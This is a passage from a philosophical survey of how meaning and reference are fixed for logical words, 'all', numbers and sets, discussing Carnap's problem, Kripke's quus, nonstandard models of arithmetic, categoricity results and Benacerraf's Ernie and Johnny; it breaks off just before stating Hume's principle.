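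Murzi and Topey argue for the local requirement because people can find one argument compelling on condition that they find others compelling. This has some force, since people do not reason by cases only with arguments that logic guarantees. Someone who knows the rules of a club may infer "the match is off" from "it is raining" and also from "the captain is ill", and so infer it from "it is raining or the captain is ill". But she has reasons for accepting both of the initial arguments. The local requirement also covers arguments that are satisfied by luck, and it is less clear that her practice commits her to anything about those.

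Bonnay and Westerståhl keep the rules and restrict the possible interpretations. They assume that at least one sentence is false and that language is *compositional*, meaning that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts and how they are put together. On Carnap's values, "it is raining" and "it is raining and it is not raining" are both false. Compositionality therefore requires their negations to have the same value, but the negation of the first is false and the negation of the second is true, because it is a theorem. Compositionality also gives "or" its usual truth table. If A and B are both false, "A or B" must have the same value as "A or A", which is false because A follows from it.

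Bonnay and Westerståhl argue for compositionality on the ground that people can learn a language with indefinitely many sentences. Murzi and Topey object that an inferentialist has to derive this principle from use. A naturalist who is less strict about inferentialism could answer that people's ability to understand new sentences is itself a natural fact. That fact supports compositionality in general, but not yet the assumption that the parts contribute truth values. Bonnay and Westerståhl show that their result still holds if sentences stand for sets of possible situations instead, provided that one keeps the full classical rules. If sentences stand only for truth values, even the weaker intuitionistic rules give the classical truth tables, which suggests that much of the result is due to the choice of values and not to the rules.

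### What "all" ranges over

The connectives are an easier case than quantifiers such as "all". Bonnay and Westerståhl prove that, even assuming compositionality, the classical rules allow "all" to mean "all A", where A is some part of the objects under discussion (the domain). A must contain every named object, and any function the language can express must yield an object in A when applied to objects in A.

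This already excludes the reading of "all numbers" that stops at 28 and so lets the law about grouping sums hold of quus. On that reading, "every number is less than 29" would be true, but since English has a name for 29, we could infer from it the false sentence "29 is less than 29". A higher limit does not help the sceptic, because the range has to include the next number after any number in it. He would also have to reinterpret "next number", as with the lists of numerals that loop.

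The rules still allow "all" to leave out things that no expression picks out. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude this by requiring that the meaning of a logical word not depend on which objects are which. If Ann is in the range and Bob is not, exchanging them gives a different range, so the meaning of "all" would depend on which is which. Only the whole domain stays the same no matter which members one exchanges. They acknowledge that nobody could discover this feature of "all" from the rules of inference, so it is a further assumption about meaning.

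Vann McGee tried to get the same result from use. He observed that people do not accept a logical rule because they have checked every expression of English. They would keep relying on it after learning a new word. The rules are therefore *open-ended*, meaning that they hold in every extension of the language. McGee's own proof relied on a principle about which sentences such extensions could contain, and that principle turned out to be false. Murzi and Topey need only the assumption that any object could have a name in some possible language:

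1. Suppose that some object is outside the range of "everything".
2. Extend the language with a name for it, say "Bob".
3. "Everything is distinct from Bob" is then true, because Bob is not in the range.
4. By the elimination rule, "Bob is distinct from Bob" follows, which is false.
5. So the rule fails in the extended language, and is not open-ended.

Field had objected to a related argument of McGee's about arithmetic. If we cannot explain how people now refer determinately to certain things, he argued, it does not help to suppose that they could name them later, since "future magic is no less mysterious than present magic." Murzi and Topey reply that the extended language only has to be possible, and people's dispositions insensitive to the difference, even if nobody could learn it. They cite a mirror that would shatter on Mars, much like Blackburn's glass on Alpha Centauri. The comparison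 works better here than for enormous sums, because a person would not need a larger brain to cope with one more name.

However, the same dispositions have another explanation. Perhaps "everything" ranges over only the things people can pick out with their present words, and the range grows whenever they add a name. Someone who used the word this way would also accept every instance of the rule in any language she came to speak, and she would not infer a falsehood at any stage. Murzi and Topey can say that her word would keep changing its meaning while ours does not, but they cannot show this from inferences alone, because her inferences are the same as ours. They could add that a constant meaning gives a simpler explanation, but they would then be relying on something other than inferential role.

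In *Categorical Quantification*, Brîncuş (2024) argues on different grounds that open-ended rules and local validity do not fix the meaning of "all" without substantial further assumptions. He thinks the *omega-rule* would fix it. For numbers, this rule lets us infer "every number is F" from the premises "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on. The rule requires infinitely many premises, so relying on it would bring back the finitude problem.

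Brîncuş uses a deviant reading from Carnap, on which "everything is F" is true if everything is F and some unrelated sentence, such as "Vienna is a city", is also true. As long as the unrelated sentence is true, the usual inferences preserve truth. Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, reply that one may not stipulate that it is true, because the deviant reading also applies to cases where Vienna is not a city, and there the introduction rule leads from truth to falsehood. This seems a good answer to that example, but it does not apply to the quantifier range that grows with the vocabulary.

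### From rational inference to a referent

Some theorists look for the assignment of contents that makes best sense of the whole person. In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a summary of a 2020 book of the same name, Williams (2021) first explains the content of perception, roughly as Neander does. On his view, beliefs and desires then have whatever contents make the person most rational, given her perceptual evidence and what she is disposed to do.

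In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams works out in detail how to get from the role of a concept to its referent. His example is moral wrongness, whose role is to lead from judgements to blame. For a concept C that behaves like "and", the argument would go:

1. Sally finds the introduction and elimination inferences for C compelling, without deriving them from anything else.
2. The correct interpretation makes Sally as rational as possible overall.
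3. An interpretation that does this also makes these particular inferences as rational as possible.
4. It is rational to make them directly if C stands for conjunction, and not if it stands for anything else.
5. So C stands for conjunction.

If C stood for disjunction, Sally would be unreasonable to infer A from "A C B". If it stood for something more demanding than conjunction, such as both sentences being true on a Tuesday, she would be unreasonable to infer "A C B" from A and B alone. Step 3 is an extra assumption, since the best reading overall might be one that makes some of her inferences unreasonable. Chalmers remarks that an inferentialist reaches the same conclusion without this assumption.

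Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, responds that inferentialists need a general account of which inferences make up a concept's role, one that works for *cat* and *carburettor* as well as for *and*. Williams has no such account and does not need one, because on his theory a concept's role matters only when it happens to affect how rational the person is. This advantage is small for logical words, since their important inferences are fairly easy to identify.

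Williams's approach also rules out Carnap's values for "or" and "not". He supposes that humans think in something like a language, and an interpretation assigns contents to its words together with rules for combining them. This excludes values that do not depend on the parts of a sentence. The approach again relies on compositionality, but here it comes from a claim about how human minds work, which psychologists could test.

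The theory is less helpful to someone who wants only natural facts, because Williams adds basic facts about when beliefs and actions are justified. Chalmers points out that a naturalist would have to replace these with non-normative features that make people rational, and doubts that there are any. He prefers to maximise the validity of key inferences, though he admits it is difficult to say which inferences those are without presupposing what the concepts mean. He thinks deduction matters more to content than morality or induction does. We can easily imagine someone with no morals, but it is very hard to imagine a thinker who regularly rejects *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B".

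### Following a rule of inference

In 1895 Lewis Carroll told a story about a tortoise who accepts the premises of a valid argument, A and B, but not its conclusion, Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as another premise but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. The usual lesson is that a premise cannot replace a rule of inference. At some point a person has to draw a conclusion without first consulting a statement that it follows.

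Inferentialists can accept this, since on their view the most basic inferences come before any understanding of what justifies them. Paul Boghossian calls such inferences blind but blameless. A person may use modus ponens without having defended it, because anyone not prepared to use it would lack the concept *if* and could not consider whether the rule was sound. He limits this to concepts that are not defective, so nobody is entitled to make inferences with "tonk". Ciecierski and Grabarczyk object that going from particular blind inferences to the general rule requires modus ponens, so the justification is circular. That is a problem for justifying logic in this way, but it matters less for what "if" means, because facts can fix the meaning of a word without anyone having to argue from them.

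Kripke's sceptic can ask, more damagingly, why we mean "and" rather than *quand*, where "A *quand* B" means "A and B" if both sentences are shorter than a million words, and "A or B" otherwise. Every inference that anyone has drawn with "and" fits *quand* equally well. Stating the rule for all sentences A and B doesn't answer the sceptic, because he can reinterpret "all" too.

Boghossian grants that this is a difficulty for inference itself. Suppose a person follows modus ponens by having a general intention to conform to it. To apply the intention, she has to reason that she should draw the conclusion in cases of a certain kind, that this is such a case, and that she should therefore draw it here. That reasoning already uses modus ponens. If following the rule is instead a disposition, Kripke's objections about error and finitude apply again. Boghossian has suggested that we may have to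 accept rule-following as something we cannot analyse further. He may be right, but a naturalistic theory of content would then lack an explanation of rule-following, which it needs.

Peacocke is more optimistic. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992) he holds that a person has the concept *and* if she finds its introduction and elimination inferences compelling because of their form. The concept refers to the truth function that makes these inferences preserve truth. This function sets a standard that her answers can fail to meet. If she is tired and infers "A and B" from A alone, she has made a mistake, whatever she is disposed to say. The function also applies to sentences that are too long for her to read.

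This answers the sceptic only if the referent has to be a truth function, which quand is not. If A is true and B is false, "A quand B" is false for short sentences and true for long ones, although the parts have the same truth values in both cases. The deviant "not" that reverses the truth value only of sentences someone will at some time deny is not a truth function either. So if the truth value of a compound depends only on the truth values of its parts, a person's inferences with short sentences settle what these words mean in long ones. The sceptic can still ask what makes that principle true of sentences nobody will ever read. The best answer is probably that people put sentences together by a single method that ignores length, much as someone adding in columns ignores how many columns she has already added.

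Compositionality does not help fix the meaning of "plus" in the same way, because quus is as compositional as addition: the value of "68 quus 57" depends only on the two numbers. Short sentences can cover all four rows of a truth table, but the table for addition has infinitely many rows. To exclude quus, a theorist needs general laws that connect the rows. One such law is that x plus the number after y is always the number after x + y, which fails for quus when x is 1 and y is 56.

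## Axioms and the meaning of number and set

The law about the number after y is half of the usual definition of addition. If S(y) is the number after y, or its *successor*, the definition consists of two equations:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

These two equations determine every sum. To find 68 + 57, one starts from 68 + 0, which is 68, and moves to the next number 57 times. Kearney (2020), in *Mathematical Determinacy and Internal Categoricity*, lists both equations among the axioms of *Peano arithmetic*, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. In a first-order theory, "all" and "some" range over the numbers themselves, not over properties or collections of numbers.

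Quus violates the second equation, because 1 quus 57 is 5, not 58. It also violates the first equation, even if "successor" had a deviant meaning all along, as the sceptic may answer. The highest value of quus is 112 (the sum of 56 and 56), so "113 quus 0" cannot equal 113, whatever "0" stands for. Moving the boundary upwards still leaves a highest value. Anyone who accepts the first equation for all numbers, with "all" unrestricted, therefore does not mean quus.

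### Bending every word at once

The sceptic can do better by changing the meanings of all the arithmetical words together. Let g be 10¹⁰⁰, and swap g and g + 1 in the number series, so that it runs …, g − 1, g + 1, g, g + 2, …. "Successor" now means the next item in this altered series. The new "plus" swaps g and g + 1 wherever they occur in the inputs, adds as usual, and swaps them again in the result. The usual sum of g − 1 and 1 is g, so the new function gives g + 1.

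Both equations remain true on this reading, as does every other truth of arithmetic. The numeral written as 1 followed by a hundred zeros now names g + 1, because g + 1 occupies that place in the series. So a person who writes out the sum of g − 1 and 1 in numerals still writes a true equation.

The same method works outside mathematics. *Determinacy of Reference, Schematic Theories, and Internal Categoricity* (Ludușan 2018) gives an example in which "Mars" names Phobos, one of the moons of Mars, and "Phobos" names Mars. "Mars is a planet" would then be false, unless "planet" is also reinterpreted to apply to Phobos and not Mars. With enough changes of this kind, every sentence keeps its truth value. Many philosophers reply that causal contact ties "Mars" to Mars, but nothing similar ties a numeral to g.

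The problem is limited for arithmetic, because the altered series is *isomorphic* to the usual one, meaning that their members can be paired off so that order, sums and products all match. Structuralists hold that mathematics is only about what isomorphic series have in common, so they see no problem here. The axioms would still fix much of the meaning of "number" if every interpretation that made them true had the structure of the ordinary numbers.

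### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

The other axioms of Peano arithmetic state that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, and they give the rules for multiplication. By the principle of induction, if 0 satisfies a formula, and the successor of any number that satisfies it does too, then every number satisfies it. The first-order theory has a separate induction axiom for each formula.

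These axioms also have nonstandard models, as the following argument shows:

1. Take all the axioms, or even all the true sentences of first-order arithmetic. Add a new name, c, and the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on.
2. Any finite selection from this list is true of the ordinary numbers, if c names a large enough one.
3. So no finite selection leads to a contradiction. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so the whole list does not lead to one either.
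4. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any first-order theory that does not lead to a contradiction is true in some structure.
5. In that structure, c is greater than every ordinary number.

Steps 2 to 4 rely on *compactness*, the principle that a list of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one.

The element c has a successor and a predecessor, the predecessor has its own predecessor, and none of these steps leads back to an ordinary number. So c belongs to a sequence that is endless in both directions, like the positive and negative integers. Twice c belongs to a later sequence of the same kind, and another lies about halfway between the two. According to *Nonstandard free groups* (2026), every countable nonstandard model (one whose elements can be put in a list) consists of the ordinary numbers followed by copies of the integers. The copies are ordered like the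 fractions, with no first or last copy and always another between any two. The models differ in how their elements add and multiply. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) mentions that there are as many of these models as there are real numbers.

In some nonstandard models, the same first-order sentences are true as in the ordinary numbers, since step 1 can start from all the true ones. In others, some of these sentences have a different truth value. Logicians can assign a number to each proof and so write a formula that is true if no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove this formula, so the formula is false in some model. That model has an element that satisfies the condition for coding a proof of 0 = 1, although it is larger than all the ordinary numbers and corresponds to no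 actual proof. But if nothing prevents "number" from applying to such elements, it is not determinately true that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

### Dedekind's theorem and "just more theory"

In 1888 Dedekind gave a stronger form of induction, a single axiom about properties: if 0 has a property, and it passes from each number to its successor, then every number has it. Any collection of numbers counts as a property, even if nobody can define it. Being an ordinary number is therefore a property, and since 0 has it and it passes to successors, every number has it and c cannot exist. The first-order axioms fail to exclude c because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in a nonstandard model.

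Dedekind proved that this *second-order* theory is categorical. Given any two models, we can match their zeros, then match the successors of matched elements, and use induction to show that every element of both models is matched. So every sentence of arithmetic is either true in all the models or false in all of them.

Nobody disputes the theorem, but it assumes that "every property" covers every collection of elements. Models that meet this condition are *full*. In a *Henkin model* the phrase covers fewer collections, though it must cover every one that a formula can define. If the collection of ordinary numbers is left out, the model can still contain c. As Picollo and Waxman (2023) explain in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, no proof system whose proofs people could check would exclude every unwanted Henkin model. A theorist could define fullness in set theory, but set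 theory also has unintended models, and in some of these a nonstandard series of numbers satisfies the definition. Kearney calls this the determinacy regress. The theorist explains which numbers people mean by relying on the idea of all collections of numbers, which is more powerful than the idea being explained.

Hilary Putnam had generalized this kind of objection in *Models and Reality* (1980). He granted that the whole use of a language, including what people observe and the theories they accept, constrains what its words mean, but he denied that people have a mysterious power to perceive mathematical objects. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, any first-order theory with an infinite model has other models that are not isomorphic to it, so accepting such a theory cannot single out one structure. Someone might protest that the extra numbers in a nonstandard model of arithmetic are unintended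 because one cannot reach them from 0 in finitely many steps. On Putnam's view, this is "just more theory". The protest adds a sentence to the theory, and the longer theory also has unintended models, in which both "finitely many" and "number" have different meanings.

This reply is strong against anyone who tries to fix the meaning of "number" by describing the numbers more fully, but much weaker against someone who appeals to a fact. If causal contact connects "Mars" with Mars, the contact fixes the reference whether or not any theory mentions it. So one can reject Putnam's reasoning about planets and still worry about numbers. Fixing the meaning of "number" would require some fact about people or the physical world that excludes the extra elements.

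### Warren and Waxman's argument

Warren and Waxman argue that there may be no such fact:

1. If mathematics is determinate, this is due either to the world or to our practice.
2. If abstract objects play no essential role in explaining what mathematical words mean, it is not due to the world.
3. If human beings have no causal powers beyond those of a computer, it is not due to our practice.
4. Abstract objects play no such role.
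5. Human beings have no such powers.
6. So mathematics is not determinate.

Warren and Waxman intend the two sources in premise 1 to be exhaustive, but would withdraw the premise if someone found a third. Premises 2 and 4 concern what they call the metaphysical constraint. A laptop with a mass of one kilogram presses on a desk with a force of 9.81 newtons. The number 9.81 does not help to hold the laptop down, and the explanation would be just as good in other units. Warren and Waxman think that numbers likewise do not help to explain what people mean. Neo-Fregean and disquotational theories try to meet the constraint by accounting for reference to numbers in other terms.

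Premises 3 and 5 concern the cognitive constraint. If thinking is a mechanical process in the brain, a computer program could in principle reproduce what a person does, even a person with unlimited time and memory who makes no mistakes. A program could therefore list the arithmetical sentences that her practice leads her to accept. Gödel showed that if such a list is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, it omits both some sentence and that sentence's negation. Mathematicians could add an axiom to settle that sentence, but the longer list would leave another sentence unsettled. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have instead argued from the determinacy of arithmetic to the conclusion that minds are not computers. Warren and Waxman reply that the computational picture of the mind is much better supported than determinacy.

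Premise 3 seems the most doubtful. Gödel's theorem shows that some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in our practice. It takes a further step to conclude that practice doesn't settle whether they are true, and Speitel (2024) rejects that step in *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*. In his view, people can completely fix the meaning of an expression without having a method for listing all the truths that contain it. For instance, a computer program's instructions can be definite even if no method will tell us whether the program ever stops. Warren and Waxman could ask what makes "ever" mean "after finitely many steps". Their critic then has to say which part of practice fixes this meaning, if proofs do not.

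### Infinitely many premises

The omega-rule allows one to infer "every number is F" from the infinitely many premises "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on. It would settle every sentence of first-order arithmetic, even when added to very weak axioms. Carnap saw no obstacle to using it in practice, but most philosophers think that following it would require abilities that no computer has.

In *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, Warren and Waxman (2019) argue that even a computer that could finish infinitely many checks would not explain the determinacy of arithmetical truth. Such a computer would make its first check in one minute, the next in half a minute, the next in a quarter, and so on, finishing them all in two minutes. Some solutions of Einstein's equations appear to permit something similar. Warren and Waxman grant that the machine is possible and works perfectly. It could test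 every even number above 2 to see whether it is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach's conjecture states. If it found no exception, it would have established the conjecture for 4, for 6, for 8 and so on, but Peano arithmetic already proves every such case that is true. Getting from the cases to "every even number" still requires the omega-rule.

The usual omega-rule settles every sentence of arithmetic, but it does not exclude every nonstandard model, because some of these agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence. In the most recent work, *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics*, Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) strengthen the rule by allowing the formula F to contain names for supposed nonstandard elements. Suppose d names one. Then "0 is different from d", "1 is different from d" and so on are all true. The rule yields "everything is different from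 d", so d is different from itself, which is absurd. With this stronger rule, Peano arithmetic is categorical, and so is a much weaker system called Q, which has no induction axioms.

Baldwin and Brîncuş argue that their result is not circular, because it uses only the notions of finite and countably infinite and does not presuppose the number series. Drawing on Carnap, they also argue that the question of how people pick out a structure is easy to answer inside set theory, by constructing the structure, and meaningless outside any such framework. Their theorem shows that categoricity does not require anything as strong as second-order logic. But the naturalist is asking about human beings, and it seems meaningful to ask which facts about them make a rule with infinitely many premises *their* rule. Warren has since argued that people can make some infinite inferences. A person may well be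 disposed to accept a generalisation if she accepts all its instances. But she will never accept infinitely many instances one by one, so this disposition needs the same kind of idealisation as a disposition to add enormous numbers.

Speitel proposes rules for the phrase "there are infinitely many" instead. One rule lets us infer from "there are infinitely many Fs" that there is at least one F, that there are at least two, and so on. The other lets us infer from all these claims together that there are infinitely many Fs. He shows that both rules preserve truth on only one meaning of the phrase. Adding the axiom that no number has infinitely many numbers below it then rules out c.

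The second rule again has infinitely many premises, so Speitel replaces it with a finite one, which says that if some relation puts the Fs in an order with a first member and no last, there are infinitely many Fs. A person could follow this rule and still treat the numbers below c in a nonstandard model as finite, because they have a last member in every ordering that the language of arithmetic can describe. The proof that only one meaning fits the rule also considers orderings that nobody has described, and assumes that whether there are infinitely many Fs does not depend on which ordering one uses. A sceptic will say that "all orderings" is no clearer than "all properties". Speitel replies that two notions can make each other more precise as people use them together, and that people can reason with a notion before it is fully determinate. That is a fair account of how people learn, but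 the deviant reading still seems possible after they have done so.

### Induction in every future language

McGee, Charles Parsons and Shaughan Lavine keep induction first-order but treat it as open-ended, so that it applies to any predicate added to the language. In Parsons's version, two people with their own number words learn to talk to each other. Suppose the first person's numbers included extra elements and the second's did not. The first could apply induction to the predicate "matches one of your numbers". Her zero matches the other person's zero, and if one of her numbers has a match, so does its successor. She would conclude that all her numbers have a match, which would be false because the extra elements have none. So if both people are right to use induction in this way, their numbers have the same structure.

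In *Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax*, Picollo and Waxman consider this a powerful objection to the view that several conflicting arithmetics are each true in their own language. But it does not show that the shared structure is the ordinary one, since both people's numbers could include the same extra elements.

To exclude nonstandard models of arithmetic, induction would have to apply to a word that is true of exactly the ordinary numbers. Warren and Waxman report a common criticism that open-ended induction amounts to a fragment of second-order logic and so can hardly achieve more than full second-order logic does. Speitel answers that being ready to use induction however the language is extended is less demanding than understanding "all properties". A person can be ready to do this without any idea of the totality of possible languages.

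This looks like a real disposition, and a language with a word for exactly the ordinary numbers seems possible. But a rival explanation fits the same behaviour, as it did for the range of "all". Perhaps "number" covers extra elements now, and would stop covering them as soon as someone introduced a word that distinguished them from the ordinary numbers. To rule this out, the theorist again has to appeal to simplicity.

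### Computable addition and endless time

People calculate sums as well as stating laws about addition, and a theorem that Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 seems to make this important. He showed that if someone labels the elements of a countable nonstandard model with ordinary numerals, no computer program can work out the labels of all the sums. In outline, every such model has an element whose divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and the other primes encodes a pattern that no program can produce. A program that could add in the model could find the remainder of that element on division by each prime, and so produce the pattern. Since people add by an algorithm, one might conclude that they mean the standard numbers.

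Tim Button and Peter Smith object that "algorithm" means a procedure that ends after finitely many steps, so a sceptic about "finite" will reinterpret "algorithm" as well. The theorist can reply that he relies on the fact that people calculate, not on a description of it. But people calculate only with numerals they can write, and a nonstandard model contains all the ordinary numbers, with their usual sums. The theorem would exclude the model's other elements only if "number" applied solely to what such calculations can reach, and the fact that people add in columns does not by itself establish that.

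Field looks for the missing fact in physics. He considers sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member, with any two events at least one second apart. He assumes that time goes on for ever, so such sets can be as large as one likes. He also assumes that time is *Archimedean*, meaning that one can get from any moment to any later one in finitely many one-second steps, so every such set is finite. One can then say that there are finitely many Fs if they can be paired off with the events in such a set, and add the axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it. A nonstandard model would violate this axiom as long as "event", "earlier" and "second" have their normal meanings, and causal contact may help to fix those meanings.

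This proposal answers the "just more theory" objection because it relies on the structure of time, not on another description of the numbers. Parsons objected that nobody could accept such claims about time without already ruling out nonstandard numbers on mathematical grounds. He asked why people who cannot form a determinate mathematical concept of finiteness should do better with a physical one. Field can answer that the structure of time does not depend on how people come to think about it. A greater worry is that the meaning of "finite" would depend on cosmology. If time came to an end, and nothing else physical could take its place, the word might have no determinate meaning, even though mathematicians would use it exactly as they do now. Field was uneasy about this too, but wrote, "I don't know any other way to secure determinacy."

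### Proofs without models

Tim Button and Sean Walsh have explored a way to use categoricity without deciding between full and Henkin models. On the view they call *internalism*, second-order logic needs no interpretation in set theory, because its rules of proof explain its meaning. Within that logic one can prove that any two series satisfying Dedekind's axioms are isomorphic, and a computer could check the proof. For each sentence of arithmetic, one can also prove that it holds in all such series or fails in all of them. If "determinately true" means "true in all such series", it seems to follow that every sentence of arithmetic is determinately true or determinately false.

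Picollo and Waxman raise two objections. The first is that the logic proves this result separately for each sentence, but does not prove the general claim that every sentence is determinate. Similarly, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove for each particular number that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove that no number does. Fischer and Zicchetti's *Internal Categoricity, Truth and Determinacy* (2023) develops a version with a primitive truth predicate, which offers a way to generalise over sentences. Picollo and Waxman think this would need infinitely many axioms and lead to similar problems.

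Their other, more serious objection concerns a sentence R that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The internalist can prove "R holds in all the series or fails in all of them". If this means that R is determinately true or determinately false, something has to explain which it is. But the internalist can appeal only to axioms and proofs, which do not decide R. Picollo and Waxman compare this to vagueness. On some theories, it is determinate that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but no particular number is determinately the one that does. Similarly, the internalist may show that there is only one structure of numbers without showing that every claim about it has a determinate truth value.

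Two papers support this assessment. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) explains that number series within a single Henkin model are all isomorphic, but series from different Henkin models may not be. The internal theorem is therefore true even in a model whose number series are all nonstandard. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) adds that the theorem compares two series only in a language that already combines them, and concludes that the theorem cannot refute someone who believes in several arithmetics. An internalist can refuse to step outside the logic to compare Henkin models, but then the facts about how people use the logic would still leave R unexplained.

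Goodsell (2021), in *Arithmetic is Determinate*, asks a different question. Warren and Waxman ask whether arithmetical *sentences* have determinate truth values, and Goodsell asks whether the numbers themselves have a determinate arrangement, however anyone talks about them. He assumes that Dedekind's axioms are determinately true and that different numbers are determinately different. He also assumes that if something is one of certain things, it is determinately one of them. In 1955, for example, it may have been indeterminate whether Sonny Rollins or John Coltrane belonged to the Miles Davis Quintet. It was never indeterminate whether Coltrane was one of Davis, Garland, Chambers, Jones and Coltrane. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

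1. Any two series that satisfy Dedekind's axioms are isomorphic.
2. Take the very things that are in fact the numbers, in their order. They determinately form such a series.
3. So whichever things the numbers are, they determinately have the same structure as these.
4. Whether an arithmetical claim is true depends only on that structure.
5. So every arithmetical claim is determinately true or determinately false.

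The assumptions are plausible, and the result is useful to anyone who fears that the numbers themselves are indeterminate. But Goodsell acknowledges that it does not show that people's words single out this arrangement. His induction axiom is also about any numbers whatever, taken together, and someone who doubts that "all properties" has a determinate meaning may also doubt that "any numbers whatever" does.

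### Why sets are harder

Set theory also has unintended models. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are *uncountable*, meaning that no list could contain them all. Yet by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, the usual first-order axioms of set theory (ZFC) have a countable model if they have any model. These results are consistent because the list of the things that serve as real numbers in the countable model exists only outside it. The model itself contains no such list, so "the real numbers are uncountable" is true in it. The axioms therefore do not ensure that "uncountable" means what mathematicians intend.

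Second-order axioms help fix the meaning of "set", as they do for arithmetic. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1930 that if two full models of second-order set theory are not isomorphic, one is isomorphic to an initial part of the other. Set theorists think of sets as forming in stages, each containing all the sets one can make from the members of earlier stages. Zermelo's models can differ only in how far the stages go. Logicians call this property *quasi-categoricity*.

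The best-known open question about sets is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no collection is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC neither refutes nor proves it, if ZFC is consistent. But the question concerns an early stage that all of Zermelo's models share, so it has the same answer in every one. Georg Kreisel argued in 1967 that the hypothesis therefore has a determinate truth value. His argument assumes that the models are full, though, which requires them to include *all* collections of the relevant things. Whether "all collections of numbers" has a determinate meaning is much the same question as whether the continuum hypothesis does.

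Warren and Waxman observe that many people take the continuum hypothesis to be indeterminate because ZFC does not settle it, but would dismiss the same argument about a sentence that Peano arithmetic does not settle. They are right that independence from some axioms is not enough to show indeterminacy in either case, but there is still a good reason to treat the cases differently. Cohen's method starts with a model of set theory and adds new sets of natural numbers without adding any numbers. The old and new models agree on every sentence of arithmetic but can disagree about the continuum hypothesis. So fixing exactly which numbers there are would not by itself fix which sets of them there are.

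Nonstandard models of arithmetic contain extra elements, and a theorist can exclude these models by securing the idea that every number is finitely many steps from 0. A countable model of set theory omits some collections. To exclude it, a theorist has to secure the idea that no collection is missing, even though most collections of numbers have no definition that anyone could state.

The proposals for arithmetic do less well for set theory. Nobody can name every set, so the omega-rule has no counterpart that people could plausibly follow. Open-ended axioms normally give quasi-categoricity at best. McGee proved full categoricity, but only by adding an axiom that all non-sets form a set and by assuming that "everything" has the same range in both theories. Field's approach would work only if the physical world had a far richer structure than endless time and people had concepts to match it.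 Goodsell reports that his logic does not establish the determinacy of set theory, even with generous assumptions about sets.

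## Reference to numbers without causal contact

Excluding every nonstandard model would still not settle which objects the numbers are, because any objects in the right order satisfy the axioms. Some philosophers conclude that it was a mistake to look for a relation between thinkers and numbers, and try to explain arithmetic without one. If they succeed, it does not matter that numbers cause nothing. But their explanations appeal to structures, definitions, practices or stories, and one can also ask what fixes the content of those.

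### Which sets are the numbers?

In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, whose parents teach them set theory before arithmetic. Each boy then learns that certain sets he already knows are what other people call numbers. Ernie learns von Neumann's definition, where each number is the set of all smaller numbers. Johnny learns Zermelo's, where each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it.

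| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | the empty set |
| 1 | {0} | {0} |
| 2 | {0, 1} | {1} |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2} | {2} |

In Benacerraf's story, two boys, Ernie and Johnny, agree about every sum and about how many marbles are in a bag, but they identify the numbers with different sets. For Ernie, 1 belongs to 3 and 17 has seventeen members. For Johnny, 1 does not belong to 3 and 17 has only one member. They quarrel over whether 3 belongs to 17, and when they ask ordinary people, the people just stare at them.

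Both definitions meet Benacerraf's conditions for a correct account of number. The laws of arithmetic follow from them, they explain counting, and they let people calculate which of two numbers is greater. Benacerraf argues that if 3 is a set, it must be some particular set, and there must be a reason for thinking so. Nobody expects a mathematician to discover that reason, as one might discover whether there is a largest pair of primes that differ by 2. Since nothing in the use of number words favours one set over another, 3 is not a set. The same reasoning applies to any other object proposed as 3, so Benacerraf concludes that numbers are not objects at all. On his view, arithmetic describes the structure that all sequences of the right kind share, and to be 3 is just to come after 2 and its predecessors and before 4 and its successors.

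There may be a fact about which object a numeral refers to even if there is no reason for it to be that object rather than another. *Arbitrary reference, numbers, and propositions* defends the view that each numeral refers to a particular object, although the choice is arbitrary and we cannot know which object it is. This view is consistent, but it leaves the naturalist with a fact about reference that no natural fact explains. Gómez-Torrente (2015) argues from the essences of numbers and sets that numbers cannot be Ernie's sets, Johnny's sets, or positions in a structure, though they might be things of some other kind.

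If Benacerraf is right, a naturalistic theory doesn't have to explain which objects numerals name, but it still has to explain which structure arithmetic describes. Benacerraf at first required that it be possible to calculate which of two numbers is greater. This condition, which he later withdrew, excludes some unusable sequences, such as one that alternates the codes of logically valid formulas with the codes of the rest, because no program can sort all formulas into these two groups. But it does not exclude nonstandard numbers, because a program can compute the order of some nonstandard sequences too. To exclude those, Benacerraf has to require that each number have only finitely many numbers before it, and "finitely many" is one of the phrases whose meaning is in doubt.

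Benacerraf also suggests doing without numbers and keeping only the number words. People count by matching things with words in a fixed order, much as they measure a plank by holding a ruler against it, and nobody asks what the marks on a ruler refer to. This should appeal to naturalists, since people do produce number words. However, every speaker stops somewhere, so what "every number" covers depends on how the words would continue. A list that loops only beyond the point anyone could reach would work equally well for counting.

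### Numbers from one-to-one correspondence

Neo-Fregeans, such as Bob Hale and Crispin Wright, agree with Frege that numerals name objects. They try to explain how by starting with whole sentences. Frege considered what philosophers now call *Hume's principle*:

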